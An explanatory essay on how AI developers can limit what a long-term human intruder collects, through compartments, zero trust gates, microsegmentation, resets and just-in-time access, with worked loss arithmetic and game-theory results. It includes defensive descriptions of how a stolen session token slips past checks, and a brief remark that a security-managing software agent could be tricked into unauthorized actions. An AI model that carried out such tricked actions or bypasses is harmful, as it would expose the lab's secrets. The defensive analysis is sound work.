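# Compartmentalization against a persistent intruder: limiting what a standing compromise of an AI lab can collect

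## What does it mean to assume a breach?

Compartmentalization means dividing an organisation's information, staff and computer systems into closed parts, so that someone who gets into one part does not also get into the rest. Intelligence agencies and weapons programmes have long worked this way. Companies that develop advanced AI now face the question of whether to do the same, because foreign governments want their secrets and the companies' networks are no more secure than anyone else's.

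Here, an intruder is anyone who collects material without authority from inside the organisation, whether a hacker with hidden access to the network or an employee who works for someone else. If an intruder stays inside an AI developer for two years while it trains several models, they see each model, the recipe behind it, the experiments that failed along the way and the plans for the next one. A thief who gets in only once copies what exists at the time, and that copy goes out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, cites a trend that gives a rough idea of how fast. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to bring a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months through better methods alone. After two years, or three halvings, a thief still using the old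 recipe would need around eight times as much computing power as the intruder who stayed to get the same result, unless the thief had picked up the improvements some other way.

A standing compromise is covert access that lasts for months or years, whereas a one-off loss is a theft limited to what someone could take at one time or from one place. Compartments and the network controls that go with them are meant to make a standing compromise do little more damage than a one-off loss.

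Nobody outside the AI labs knows whether any of them has a standing compromise now. The investor Marc Andreessen has said he assumes that China gets "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code, a remark that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner quoted in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Andreessen gave no evidence. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting AI models from theft, wrote that most intrusions by advanced groups persist for years before discovery. The study it cites is about the lifetime of undisclosed software flaws, which can differ from the lifetime of an intrusion, so the "years" should be taken loosely. RAND's interviews are more telling, because many national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, the absence of alarms is weak evidence that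 a lab has no intruder.

### From the wall to the interior

Assuming a breach means designing defences as if an attacker already controls some account or machine. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, also sets security guidance for sensitive government networks. Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) contains the current official US wording, and tells organisations to operate as though an adversary "already has presence within the environment". In practice, this means refusing every request that no policy expressly allows, and continuously logging and inspecting changes, access and traffic.

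The idea of assuming a breach is older than the slogan. In December 2010, Debora Plunkett, who then ran the NSA's defensive side, told a conference that "we have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in", Fox News reported. Plunkett added that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed. The remarks came after some 250,000 American diplomatic cables appeared online, according to eWeek.

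The older design was a defended perimeter around a trusted interior. Firewalls and logins guarded the edge, and a machine inside it could talk to most other machines inside it. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) write in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the reference text of the US standards institute NIST, that once attackers are through the perimeter, nothing hinders their movement from the first compromised account or machine to others, known as lateral movement. Remote staff and cloud services have also left many organisations without a single edge to defend. Organisations have to stop trusting the interior, but few remove their perimeter defences. Rose and colleagues expect most to run a mixture of the old and new designs for a long time, and the NSA describes its approach as an addition to perimeter defences.

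NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) gives an example in which an attacker takes over an employee's computer through malicious code on the web. On a conventional network, the attacker uses the employee's login, maps the network, gains higher privileges and eventually reaches "vast stores of data". On a network with internal boundaries and constant checks, the attacker can still pass for the employee, because he controls both the account and the machine, but he gets only what that employee's role allows. The NSA acknowledges that some compromise still occurs, but expects less damage and quicker detection. The example is an advocate's illustration with no measurement behind it, but it shows how the defender's work changes from keeping attackers out to picking a laptop, assuming it is hostile, and working out everything an intruder can get to from there. This is the laptop's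 reach, which practitioners also call the blast radius.

The NSA warns that administrators may tire of denying access by default and always assuming an attack is under way, and that the benefits shrink or disappear if they become lax.

### Three families of measure

Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them, so an intruder who gets into one zone can't move freely to the others. Microsegmentation does the same for individual machines or programs.

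Zero trust is an architecture that checks identity, device and permission on every request, even when the request comes from the internal network. John Kindervag coined the term at the research firm Forrester, though an industry group called the Jericho Forum had publicised much of the idea in 2004. Similarly, a hospital medicine cabinet might read a nurse's badge at every opening, even though the nurse has already badged into the ward.

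Need-to-know is the rule that people get access to information only if their task requires it, whatever their clearance or employment. A surgeon with twenty years at a hospital still should not open the file of another doctor's patient. The rule also covers what colleagues tell each other in conversation, which a firewall cannot control. A compartment applies need-to-know to a whole set of information, people and systems, and excludes everyone not expressly admitted.

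### What there is to take

The best-known asset at an AI developer is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. Another asset is algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights ranging from a few sentences of conversation to tens of thousands of lines of code. The same insight is usually in the code, a design document, a message thread and the heads of the people who worked it out.

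An intruder can also collect the code itself, the results of experiments, and the plans and messages in which staff decide what to try next. Even failed experiments are valuable, though this is easy to overlook. Developers spend part of their computing budgets learning what does not work, and a rival who reads the results avoids that expense. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the computing cost of one model's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, though it also used that hardware for much other work.

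These assets are not all stored in the same place, as a break-in at OpenAI showed. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got in with the help of a competitor's AI model while working under OpenAI's bug bounty program (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that they reached the company's main code repository in July 2026. People familiar with the repository said it held core algorithmic secrets but no weights. OpenAI said its review had found only limited reading of repository metadata and code changes. An outsider could therefore reach a repository of algorithmic secrets without getting near the weights, and an assessment that counted only stolen weights would have missed that exposure.

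### One copy or a continuing flow

An intruder needs to copy a model's weights file only once. Stealing it again adds nothing, and catching the intruder the next day does not undo the theft. Whoever holds the file can run or adapt the model without doing their own research, provided they have the two prerequisites RAND lists: the computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

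Research is different because the developer is still producing it, so no intruder can take all of it at once. Stolen research stays useful across several generations of models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. This would have required computers, data and engineers, so a stolen insight is worth much more to some thieves than to others. Some insights also stop giving an advantage within weeks, as others find the same thing, while some give one for years.

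A defender can still limit the loss of research after a breach, because that loss grows the longer the intruder stays. Evicting the intruder after six months protects everything the developer learns from the seventh month on, and confining him to one project in the meantime protects the other projects. With a weights file, an hour of access can be as bad as a year if the hour is long enough to copy it. The distinction between weights and research is not sharp, however. A developer that trains new models every few months also keeps producing new weights files, and a compact idea can leak in full in one conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

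Whether to protect algorithmic secrets or model weights first is disputed. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that algorithmic secrets needed the highest protection years before weights did. He reasoned that a stolen copy of GPT-4, then a leading model, would give a rival little lasting benefit, whereas the methods then under development would go into much stronger systems later. He estimated that those secrets were worth as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. That estimate extrapolates the same trend of roughly threefold yearly gains and assumes that rivals don't find the methods themselves. RAND started with the weights that same year, arguing that they combine everything expensive about a model and are easier to guard, since far fewer people need to read them than need to know the architecture. Aschenbrenner's case is stronger against a standing compromise, because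 a persistent intruder is best placed to collect new research. But his reason for putting weights second has weakened since then, because models have become far more capable.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

How much a developer can protect depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation, and matches a security level to each.

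| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical operations | Aim of the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | Level 1: likely to stop amateurs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; low-priority work by skilled groups | Level 2: likely to stop most opportunistic professionals |
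| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders with fewer means but real access | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Level 3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state infrastructure | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state groups | Level 4: likely to stop most of these |
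| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states | Level 5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these |

The levels are labelled WSL for weights and ISL for algorithmic insights, and a developer may aim for different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company at WSL4 and ISL2. For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks necessary. The lists rest on expert judgement, gathered through interviews with about thirty specialists for weights and through a workshop and follow-up talks with twenty for insights. The experts largely agreed on the lower two levels. At the top, some interviewees thought the level 3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

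The budgets may also be out of date. RAND set them in 2024, and the 2026 report reprints them unchanged. The three Hacktron researchers went from spotting a flaw in the software of OpenAI's discussion forum to a working attack in about a day, a small effort even by the standards of OC2. The security firm ThreatDown reports that criminals can buy access to similar AI-enhanced accounts for as little as $800, which is within the budget of the amateur in the first row. One case involving skilled professionals is not enough to revise the scale, but it suggests that attackers can now do more with a given budget than they could when RAND wrote the table.

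Assuming a breach becomes mandatory at level 3. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for level 2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At level 3, the designer must assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities because they work at the organization, know of undisclosed software flaws, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. The attackers considered are still criminal gangs, corporate spies and employees with a grievance.

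Only levels 4 and 5 address foreign intelligence services. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a valuable AI company could become a target without being anyone's highest priority. An engineer who copies files out of resentment belongs to OC3, but one recruited or planted by a state combines the same access with an intelligence service's patience and tradecraft. Such an engineer, or a state's hackers with an equally well-hidden foothold, is the most likely source of a compromise that lasts for years. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach level 5 for weights, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

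## How does a compartment cap what an intruder can collect?

How much an intruder collects depends on how many projects he can read and for how long. Two years inside one project yield as much material as two months inside twelve. A lab that assumes a breach therefore needs boundaries between projects, along with expiring credentials and regular rebuilding of machines, so that access gained in March stops working by June. It needs both kinds of limit because a patient intruder will find a way across many boundaries if he has years to do it, and because resets achieve little on a flat network, where nothing separates the projects and one surviving foothold gives him access to all of them again.

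### The arithmetic of reach and time

Suppose a lab runs twelve projects, each producing one unit of new material a month, and an intruder has access to one project for 24 months. The numbers in this example keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real lab.

On a flat network, whoever holds one project can read all twelve, so the lab loses 12 × 24 = 288 units.

Now give each project its own compartment, and let the intruder break into each of the other eleven at a constant rate, h, of 5% a month. The chance that a particular compartment is still closed after t months is e^(−ht), the formula that also describes radioactive decay, so the chance that it has fallen is 1 − e^(−ht). That comes to about 5% after one month, 26% after six and 70% after 24. A fallen compartment loses one unit a month from then on. Its expected loss over a stay of T months is therefore the chance of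 having fallen, added up over the whole stay:

∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−ht)) dt = T − (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

With h = 0.05 and T = 24, the right-hand side is 24 − 0.699/0.05, or about 10 units. Eleven compartments together lose about 110 units. The project the intruder held all along loses another 24, which brings the total to 134, or 47% of the loss on the flat network.

Now suppose the lab undoes every crossing at the end of each quarter but never finds the original foothold. The intruder has to start again every three months, so T is now 3, and each compartment loses 3 − 0.139/0.05, or about 0.21 units a quarter. That makes 19 units over eight quarters and eleven compartments, and adding the same 24 brings the total to about 43, or 15%.

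Resets work this well because the loss grows with the square of the time while crossings are still rare. A longer stay brings more crossings and gives the intruder longer to read behind each one, so for short stays the formula is close to hT²/2. Early detection helps for the same reason. With no resets, an intruder whom the lab evicts after 12 months has collected about 45 units, a third of what he would have had after 24. Neither boundaries nor resets reduce what he takes from the project he started in, so the lab has to find him to stop that loss.

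### When one system opens every compartment

Compartments usually depend on some of the same systems, such as the identity provider, which verifies every login, or the store that holds the encryption keys. An intruder who controls the identity provider can issue himself valid credentials for any project, so he doesn't have to breach compartments one at a time, as this section has assumed so far. Intruders have targeted such systems in real corporate breaches.

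Suppose intruders compromise this shared control system at a rate of 2% a month, and the lab never notices, so the compromise is permanent. A compartment is closed only if the control system is uncompromised and nobody has crossed into the compartment since the last reset. The chance of both is e^(−0.02t) × e^(−0.05s), where t is the number of months since the start and s the number since the last reset. Over eight quarters, each compartment is closed for an average of 17.7 of the 24 months and open for 6.3. Eleven compartments together lose 69 units, and the total loss rises from 43 to about 93, or 32% of the flat network's loss.

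The same calculation with other reset intervals gives these illustrative losses:

| The lab undoes crossings | Control system holds | Control system falls at 2% a month, permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 134 (47%) | 160 (56%) |
| Every year | 89 (31%) | 128 (45%) |
| Every quarter | 43 (15%) | 93 (32%) |
| Every month | 30 (11%) | 83 (29%) |

Once the control system is vulnerable, moving from quarterly to monthly resets saves only 10 units out of 93, because most of the remaining loss comes through the control system, which the resets don't cover. If the lab could also remove the intruder from the control system every quarter, the loss would drop to about 50. A lab with good compartments and a weak identity provider should therefore strengthen the identity provider next.

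### Can a system become secure again?

The example takes for granted that a reset works. Cryptographers and game theorists have studied when it does, and their answers come with conditions.

The oldest result comes from *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991), which considers an attacker with unlimited computing power who can control only a certain fraction of a network's machines at any one time. The attacker can leave some machines and take over others, so he may eventually have controlled every one. Ostrovsky and Yung proved that if the fraction is small enough, the network can still keep a secret hidden and intact.

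Their method splits the secret into shares held by different machines. In outline, each share is a point on a random curve whose height at zero is the secret. Recovering the secret takes a certain number of shares, and any fewer reveal nothing about it. An attacker who broke into one machine after another could eventually collect enough. To prevent this, the machines repeatedly add a new random curve whose height at zero is 0, which changes every share but not the secret, and they erase their old shares. Shares stolen before and after an update can't be combined to recover the secret.

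Ostrovsky and Yung's method is the best case for limiting reach and time together, since the intruder can visit every part of the system and still not get the whole secret. The proof holds even if he sits undetected on the same machine forever, provided he never controls too many machines at once. But the method needs detection and recovery to keep up with infection, a clean copy of the software to reboot from, fresh randomness that the attacker cannot predict, and machines that really erase what they should. Ostrovsky and Yung argued that network viruses usually become noticeable if they stay long enough, which fits the worms of that era better than an intelligence service that works to stay quiet. The method also suits secrets that nobody has to read whole, such as a signing key. Researchers have to read a design document to use it, so anyone who has taken over their account can read it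 too.

#### The game of stealthy takeover

How often to reset depends on cost. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this choice as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can seize it at any time at a fixed cost, and neither sees the other's moves. Each player's score is the share of time they control the resource minus the cost of their moves.

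If the defender resets at regular intervals and the attacker breaks in less often, at unrelated times, a break-in falls on average halfway between two resets and gives the attacker half an interval of control. If a break-in costs him more than that control is worth, he does better not to attack. So if a break-in costs as much as k months of control are worth to him, he gives up once the defender resets more often than every 2k months.

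When the defender's moves cost less than the attacker's and each side moves at its best rate, the attacker controls the resource for a fraction of the time equal to half the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's. If a reset costs the lab a tenth of what a break-in costs the intruder, the intruder holds the resource 5% of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend making resets cheap, and they see particular promise in virtual machines, which a defender can easily rebuild from a clean image.

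A state looks much harder to deter. Suppose a break-in costs $100,000 and a month of a leading lab's research is worth $10 million to the state that steals it (both numbers are invented). Then k is a hundredth of a month, about seven hours, and the lab would have to reset everything roughly every 15 hours to make the attack unprofitable. Quarterly resets would shorten the intruder's time in each compartment but would not deter him.

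A regular schedule is also predictable. An attacker who learns when the last reset happened can break in right after each one and keep control most of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that certain kinds of random intervals remove this advantage, because the attacker's best response is then to move at regular intervals, regardless of what he has learned. A lab that rebuilds its machines on the first of every quarter would do better to vary the date.

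The game assumes that every move wins the whole resource and that what matters is holding it over time. The paper excludes attackers with a "one-time mission". *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, keeps the rule that no one can control only part of the resource. A single round of the game therefore describes one compartment fairly well, but it leaves out how an intruder gets from one compartment to the next.

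#### Healing after the keys are gone

*On Post-Compromise Security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) showed that under some conditions, security can return after an attacker compromises one party to a conversation. It called this property post-compromise security and proved it for two kinds of compromise. Cryptographers had long assumed that after a full compromise, nothing could be guaranteed about later conversations with that party.

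In the milder kind of compromise, the attacker can use a secret key for a while without learning it, for example because the key is in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages but never reveals the key. Ending his access restores security only if the protocol requires something fresh each time. *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (Garratt, 2018) gives the example of a simple protocol in which a signature does not depend on the other party's message. An attacker with an afternoon's access can have the device sign a message he chooses, keep the signed message, and use it to impersonate the owner months later. Requiring the signature to cover a random challenge prevents this, because the attacker cannot predict the challenge and have it signed in advance.

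In the severe kind of compromise, the attacker copies the key itself. To recover, the two honest parties need at least one later exchange that the attacker does not compromise. They mix a fresh secret from that exchange into all their subsequent keys, so the stolen key alone no longer lets the attacker in. If he interferes with every exchange, he never gets locked out. Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp refresh their keys this way.

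Users of those apps do not get the full benefit, because people lose phones and restore old backups, and the apps have to let someone who has lost the latest keys start again. *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems* (Cremers, Medinger and Naska, 2024) proves that any system that must survive certain losses of this kind cannot give its users full post-compromise security. In Signal, two users can have up to 40 sessions behind what looks like a single conversation, and an attacker with a user's long-term secrets can open a new session even after all the existing ones have healed.

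An AI lab has the same difficulty with its staff. Engineers lose laptops and forget passwords, and the procedure that restores their access can also admit an intruder who has the same proofs of identity. If a quarterly reset leaves that procedure unchanged, the intruder may be able to get back in, and the example's figure of 43 units would then be too optimistic.

### How much sharing is worth the exposure?

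Smaller compartments reduce an intruder's reach, but they also stop colleagues from helping each other. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, analysed this trade-off for criminal organisations. In their model, members can give other members compromising information about themselves, and they stay cooperative because whoever holds it can punish them. But when the police catch the holder, they also catch everyone whose information he has, and everyone whose information those people have. A member's risk therefore depends on everyone through whom the police could reach him, directly or indirectly, much as a project's risk depends on every account through which an intruder could reach it.

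In a four-person example, the best structure depends on how likely each member is to be caught. The organisation gains 1 for each member who confides in somebody and loses 2 for each member caught. The police catch members A and B with a probability of 1/4 each. If A confides in B, the expected loss rises by 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, because the link only matters when B is caught and A would otherwise have escaped. C and D run a higher risk, β. If C confides in D, the added loss is 2β(1 − β). If C confides in one of the linked pair A and B, it is 7/8 × (1 − β). The loss from confiding in D is smaller as long as β is below 7/16. Above that, D is too likely to be caught, and both C and D should confide in A or B.

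Similarly, in the general case, if everyone runs about the same risk of getting caught, the best organisation either shares nothing or consists of separate pairs. If the risks differ enough, the best organisation is a hierarchy in which the members most likely to get caught confide in the one or two least likely to.

For a lab, this is an argument for a central hub, provided that the hub is much harder to compromise than everything around it. In the worked example, the control system has a 2% chance of being compromised each month, compared with 5% for a compartment, and it still more than doubles the loss, which suggests that the gap needs to be wider. Baccara and Bar-Isaac also find that the police can sometimes do better by leaving one member alone, because the others then build a hierarchy around him that serves them less well than pairs would have. An organisation that chooses its hub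 because nobody seems to be attacking it may be making the choice its opponent intended.

The preference for pairs does not carry over to research. In the model, one holder of compromising information can already inflict the full punishment, so telling a second person adds nothing. A research result can still be useful to the tenth colleague who hears it. Baccara and Bar-Isaac do think the trade-off applies to legitimate firms, which gain from sharing information internally but then lose more when a rival hires away their staff. They mention secrecy in research departments as an example.

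### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The model does not fit a weights file, because an intruder needs only one short visit to copy it. The risk is instead the chance that the intruder enters the file's compartment at least once, 1 − e^(−hT), which is 70% at a rate h of 5% a month over T = 24 months. Quarterly resets do not change this chance. The compartment has an 86% chance of staying secure through any one quarter and a 30% chance of staying secure through eight in a row, the same as without resets. A reset helps only if it comes before the intruder has finished copying. Otherwise the lab has to make crossings into the compartment rarer, and reducing the two-year risk to 5% would require cutting the monthly rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

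Old research documents cause a similar problem. The example counts a month's material as lost only if the intruder has access during that month, but most projects keep their files, so an intruder who gets in during month 20 may be able to read the previous nineteen months as well. If everything stays readable, the expected loss rises from 43 to about 146 units with quarterly resets and from 134 to 208 without them, which means resets cut the loss by about 30% instead of 68%. Messaging protocols address this with forward secrecy, which protects messages sent before a compromise, whereas post-compromise security protects those sent afterwards. A lab could do something comparable by moving finished work into a store that ordinary project accounts cannot open.

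Counting units also assumes that each is worth the same wherever the intruder finds it. *FlipThem* extends the takeover game to several resources, and *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) summarises the two other cases it allows for, in which the attacker needs either every resource or any one of them. If a training method has three parts in three compartments, each useless without the others, then at 5% a month and without resets the intruder has a 34% chance of getting all three in two years. If the three compartments instead each hold a copy of one decisive idea, his chance of getting it is 97%. Resets change neither figure, because he keeps his copies of whatever he has read. A lab can't make a stolen research finding worthless by changing the original, as a network can with old shares of a key.

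The constant rate of crossing has some support. In intrusion experiments that Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) analysed in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, the times between breaches fitted a constant rate, at least during the main phase of an attack. Attackers were less likely to succeed while they were still learning, and again when they had run out of standard methods. Field evidence is less favourable: in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, Holm examined the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years and found that other distributions fitted better than a constant rate. Each successive intrusion into the same system also tended to take less time.

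Crossings can also depend on each other, as when one stolen credential or software flaw opens several compartments at once. This need not change the average loss, but it makes the outcomes more spread out. In the extreme case, all eleven compartments open together, with a 5% chance each month. The expected loss without resets is still 134 units, but the lab has a 30% chance of losing only 24 units and a 48% chance of losing more than half of everything it produces.

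The average rises if an intruder learns from each success. Holm's finding concerns repeated intrusions into one system, but someone who has crossed one boundary in a lab has probably seen how the lab builds the others. If the first crossing doubles his rate for all later ones, the loss without resets rises from 134 to about 179 units. Resets can remove the access he gained but not his knowledge of how he gained it, so his next crossing may be quicker.

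## How do segmentation and zero trust enforce the boundaries?

On a modern network, the boundary around a project is mostly software. A program in front of each file store or server refuses any connection that the organisation's access rules don't allow. NIST's reference text describes how the parts of such a system work together.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab wants to open a file of experimental results in another team's store. She is using a lab-issued laptop and logged in this morning with a password and a hardware key.

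Rose and colleagues divide the work between three components. A policy engine grants or denies the request, a policy administrator carries out the decision, and a policy enforcement point acts as the gate in front of the store. If the lab has also installed a small program called an agent on her laptop, the request goes like this:

1. The agent intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
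2. The policy engine compares the request with the lab's rules and with current information about her and the laptop. It grants or denies access and logs the decision.
3. If it grants access, the administrator sends the agent and the gate what they need to connect, such as a network address and a temporary encryption key.
4. The agent and the gate open an encrypted connection, and she reads the file.
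5. The administrator closes the connection when she finishes, when the session times out, or when she fails to prove her identity again on request. A security alert can also end it.

The three components exchange instructions over a separate control network that laptops and file stores cannot reach directly, so an intruder on an ordinary machine can't just order the gate to open. Until the administrator sets up a path, the store accepts no connection from the laptop, and a network scan may not reveal that the store exists.

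The policy engine uses several kinds of information. The identity system supplies the researcher's account, her privileges and the result of her login. A device inventory shows whether the laptop belongs to the lab, whether its software is intact and up to date, and whether it has known vulnerabilities. The store has its own minimum requirements, such as a second login factor or a ban on connections from abroad. Activity logs show how she usually works, and outside services supply warnings about new attacks.

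Her task is harder to check, because no component can determine why she wants the file. People therefore have to write need-to-know into the access rules beforehand. Rose and colleagues want the data's custodians and the people responsible for the work to set the requirements together. They also want privileges to go to individuals rather than to everyone who fits a role. If the other team has given the whole research department access to save itself trouble, the gate will let in anyone from the department even when it works correctly.

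A lab can require a request to meet a condition on every one of these signals, or it can combine them into a score that must pass a threshold. It can also judge each request alone or compare it with the person's recent history. Rose and colleagues recommend using history where possible. In their example, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, and the system may send an alert if the number suddenly exceeds 100.

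### The same request from an intruder

After the researcher logs in, her laptop holds a session token, a string of characters it sends with each request so that she doesn't have to log in again. An intruder who steals the token doesn't need her password or hardware key, because she has already passed both checks. How far he gets depends on whether he uses the token from his own machine or from her laptop.

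| Check | Token copied to his own machine | Token used through her laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Has the user logged in? | Lets him through | Lets him through |
| Does the device belong to the lab? | Stops him, if the laptop has to prove itself with a key that cannot leave it | Lets him through |
| Is the device healthy? | Usually stops him, since the lab has no record of his machine | Stops him only if a scan recognises his software |
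| May this account open the store? | Lets him through | Lets him through |
| Are the time, place and volume normal? | May stop him | Lets him through if he imitates her habits |
| May this account open a third team's store? | Stops him | Stops him |

The device check is the main defence against a copied token, but its reliability depends on how much the lab can see of the device. Some organisations let staff connect through a web portal without installing an agent, which is convenient for people using their own computers. Rose and colleagues warn that the portal can examine such a device only while it is connected, and may miss malware or unpatched flaws.

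An intruder who controls a user's laptop has her token, device key and usual location. One variant of zero trust architecture runs approved applications in a sealed part of the laptop and refuses requests from any other program on it. This stops a malicious program running alongside the approved ones. It does much less against an intruder who controls the operating system, since he can usually interfere with any program running on it.

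Rose and colleagues expect comparison with past behaviour to help even when an attacker stays close to an account's normal pattern, but their own example suggests it may catch little. An intruder could copy 25 records every working day on top of the officer's own 25, and the total of 50 would be half the number that sets off the alert. After two years the intruder would have about 12,500 records. Alerts on volume work better against an intruder who copies records quickly than against a standing compromise.

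The architecture does reliably keep the intruder out of stores that the researcher can't open. To get into those, he needs another account, and Rose and colleagues expect attackers to target the accounts with access to what they want. The lab's access rules list which accounts those are, so the database that holds the rules needs some of the tightest protection in the company.

### Zones and single machines

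The gates work only if traffic has to pass through them. In a traditional design, called macrosegmentation, a company puts its office computers in one zone and its servers in another, with a firewall between them. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), from CISA, the lead US agency for civilian cybersecurity, explains that when a data centre forms a single zone, any compromised office computer may be able to reach every server. With microsegmentation, each server can communicate only with the others it needs for its job.

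In a zone of 100 servers where each can open a connection to every other, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible connections. If each server needs to open only three, the lab can use microsegmentation to block all but 300, or 97% of them. This reduces the intruder's eventual reach by far less than 97%. From the first server he can attack three others, from those nine more, then 27, then 81, so if the connections hardly overlap, he can cover the whole zone in four steps. But he can no longer attack all 99 directly from the first server. He has to break into one machine to get a chance at the next, and each attempt may give him away.

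A lab can enforce these rules in network equipment, in software on each machine, or in the layer that runs its virtual machines. CISA notes that network equipment is familiar and works with old systems, but may show little about which user or program is sending the traffic. Software on each machine can show more, but the lab has to install and maintain it on every one. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can also switch off the rules that run there, so the rules on other machines must still block him when that happens. CISA advises organisations to work out how an adversary could bypass each kind of segmentation, and to monitor any bypass they cannot block.

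Before blocking anything, the lab has to learn which connections it needs. CISA suggests first running new rules in a permissive mode that only flags violations, which reveals forgotten dependencies before the rules break something. The NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar* likewise treats a map of data flows as the foundation for segmentation. Under an assumed breach, however, the recorded traffic may include the intruder's. The lab has to check that each connection on the map has a legitimate purpose, or its new rules may allow the intruder's connections too.

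#### Traffic going out

Most firewalls began as a defence against incoming connections, but an intruder who is already inside needs outgoing ones to receive instructions and send home what he collects. If the lab denies outbound traffic by default, machines in a compartment can contact only the destinations on an approved list.

The intruder can still misuse an approved destination, for instance by uploading files to his own account at a cloud service the lab uses. The lab can slow this by limiting how fast data can leave. At 10 kilobytes a second, a terabyte of weights would take a little over three years to upload. A code base of 50,000 lines, at roughly 40 characters a line, is 2 megabytes and would take less than four minutes. Outbound limits therefore protect weights far better than they protect algorithmic insights, some of which fit in a short message.

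### Machines that prove who they are

Much of the traffic in a lab passes between programs, with no person logging in. A scheduler starts a training job, the job fetches data, and another service saves the results. On a flat network, a service may accept a request only because it comes from an internal address, so an intruder on a neighbouring machine can send requests that the service will accept.

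Services can instead verify each other. Each one holds a private key and a certificate, a signed statement from the lab's certificate authority that links the key to the service's name. When two services connect, each proves that it holds its key by signing data from that exchange. An intruder without the scheduler's key cannot pose as the scheduler, even if he can read and alter all the traffic on the network. If he takes over the scheduler, though, he can use its key, and every service that trusts the scheduler will accept his requests. Certificates that expire within hours limit how long a copied key stays useful.

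Machine identity depends on cryptography. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced on December 5, 2026 that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Programs can also be easier to exploit than people. Rose and colleagues point out that a software agent that manages security may need only a simple key to log in, while a human administrator would need a second factor. An attacker might steal that key, or trick the agent into doing something the attacker isn't authorized to do.

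### Limits on time, people and keys

Segmentation and identity checks determine who can reach a store. Several other controls limit how long that access lasts and how much one account can do with it.

Standing access lets the researcher's account open the other team's store every day, even when she isn't using it. Under just-in-time access, she requests entry for a stated purpose and loses it after, say, eight hours. If she needs the store two days a month, an intruder who has stolen her account can use her access only on those days. On other days, the intruder would have to request access in her name, which leaves a record that she or the store's owners may notice.

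Limiting how long each access grant lasts may barely reduce what a patient intruder collects, even if it cuts the total time access is open by more than 90%. If each grant opens the whole store, he can wait for the user's next visit and copy everything the team has added since the last one, getting the same material up to a month late. To reduce what he collects, grants also have to be limited to particular files.

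Two-person approval requires a second employee to confirm an action, such as copying a weights file or changing an access rule. An intruder with one stolen account then has to take over a second account or persuade another employee to approve, and the approver often sees only a short description that the requester wrote. Approval protects most when requests are rare enough for people to read them and no single administrator can switch off the requirement.

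Separate encryption keys protect a compartment from people who handle its data without needing to read it. The lab encrypts each compartment's files with a different key, so one leaked key doesn't expose the whole lab's files. A key service decrypts them only for accounts that belong to the compartment, and someone who steals a backup or controls the storage system gets unreadable files. But separate keys don't help against the intruder in the researcher's session, because the key service decrypts files for him just as it would for her. If all the keys sit in one service, that service is also a shared control system, like the identity provider.

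### Isolation on the machine and off the network

Two projects may also share a physical computer, where network rules do little to separate them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls which programs can use which files, memory and network connections. A lab can have the kernel confine each job to its own files, so that malicious code in one experiment can't read another experiment's files.

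The strength of this wall depends on what the jobs still share. Containers, which package programs so that many can run side by side, normally share a kernel, so one serious flaw in it can let an intruder into all of them. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a smaller layer of software keeps the machines apart. An intruder has to find a flaw in that layer to cross between them, which is usually harder than finding one in a shared kernel.

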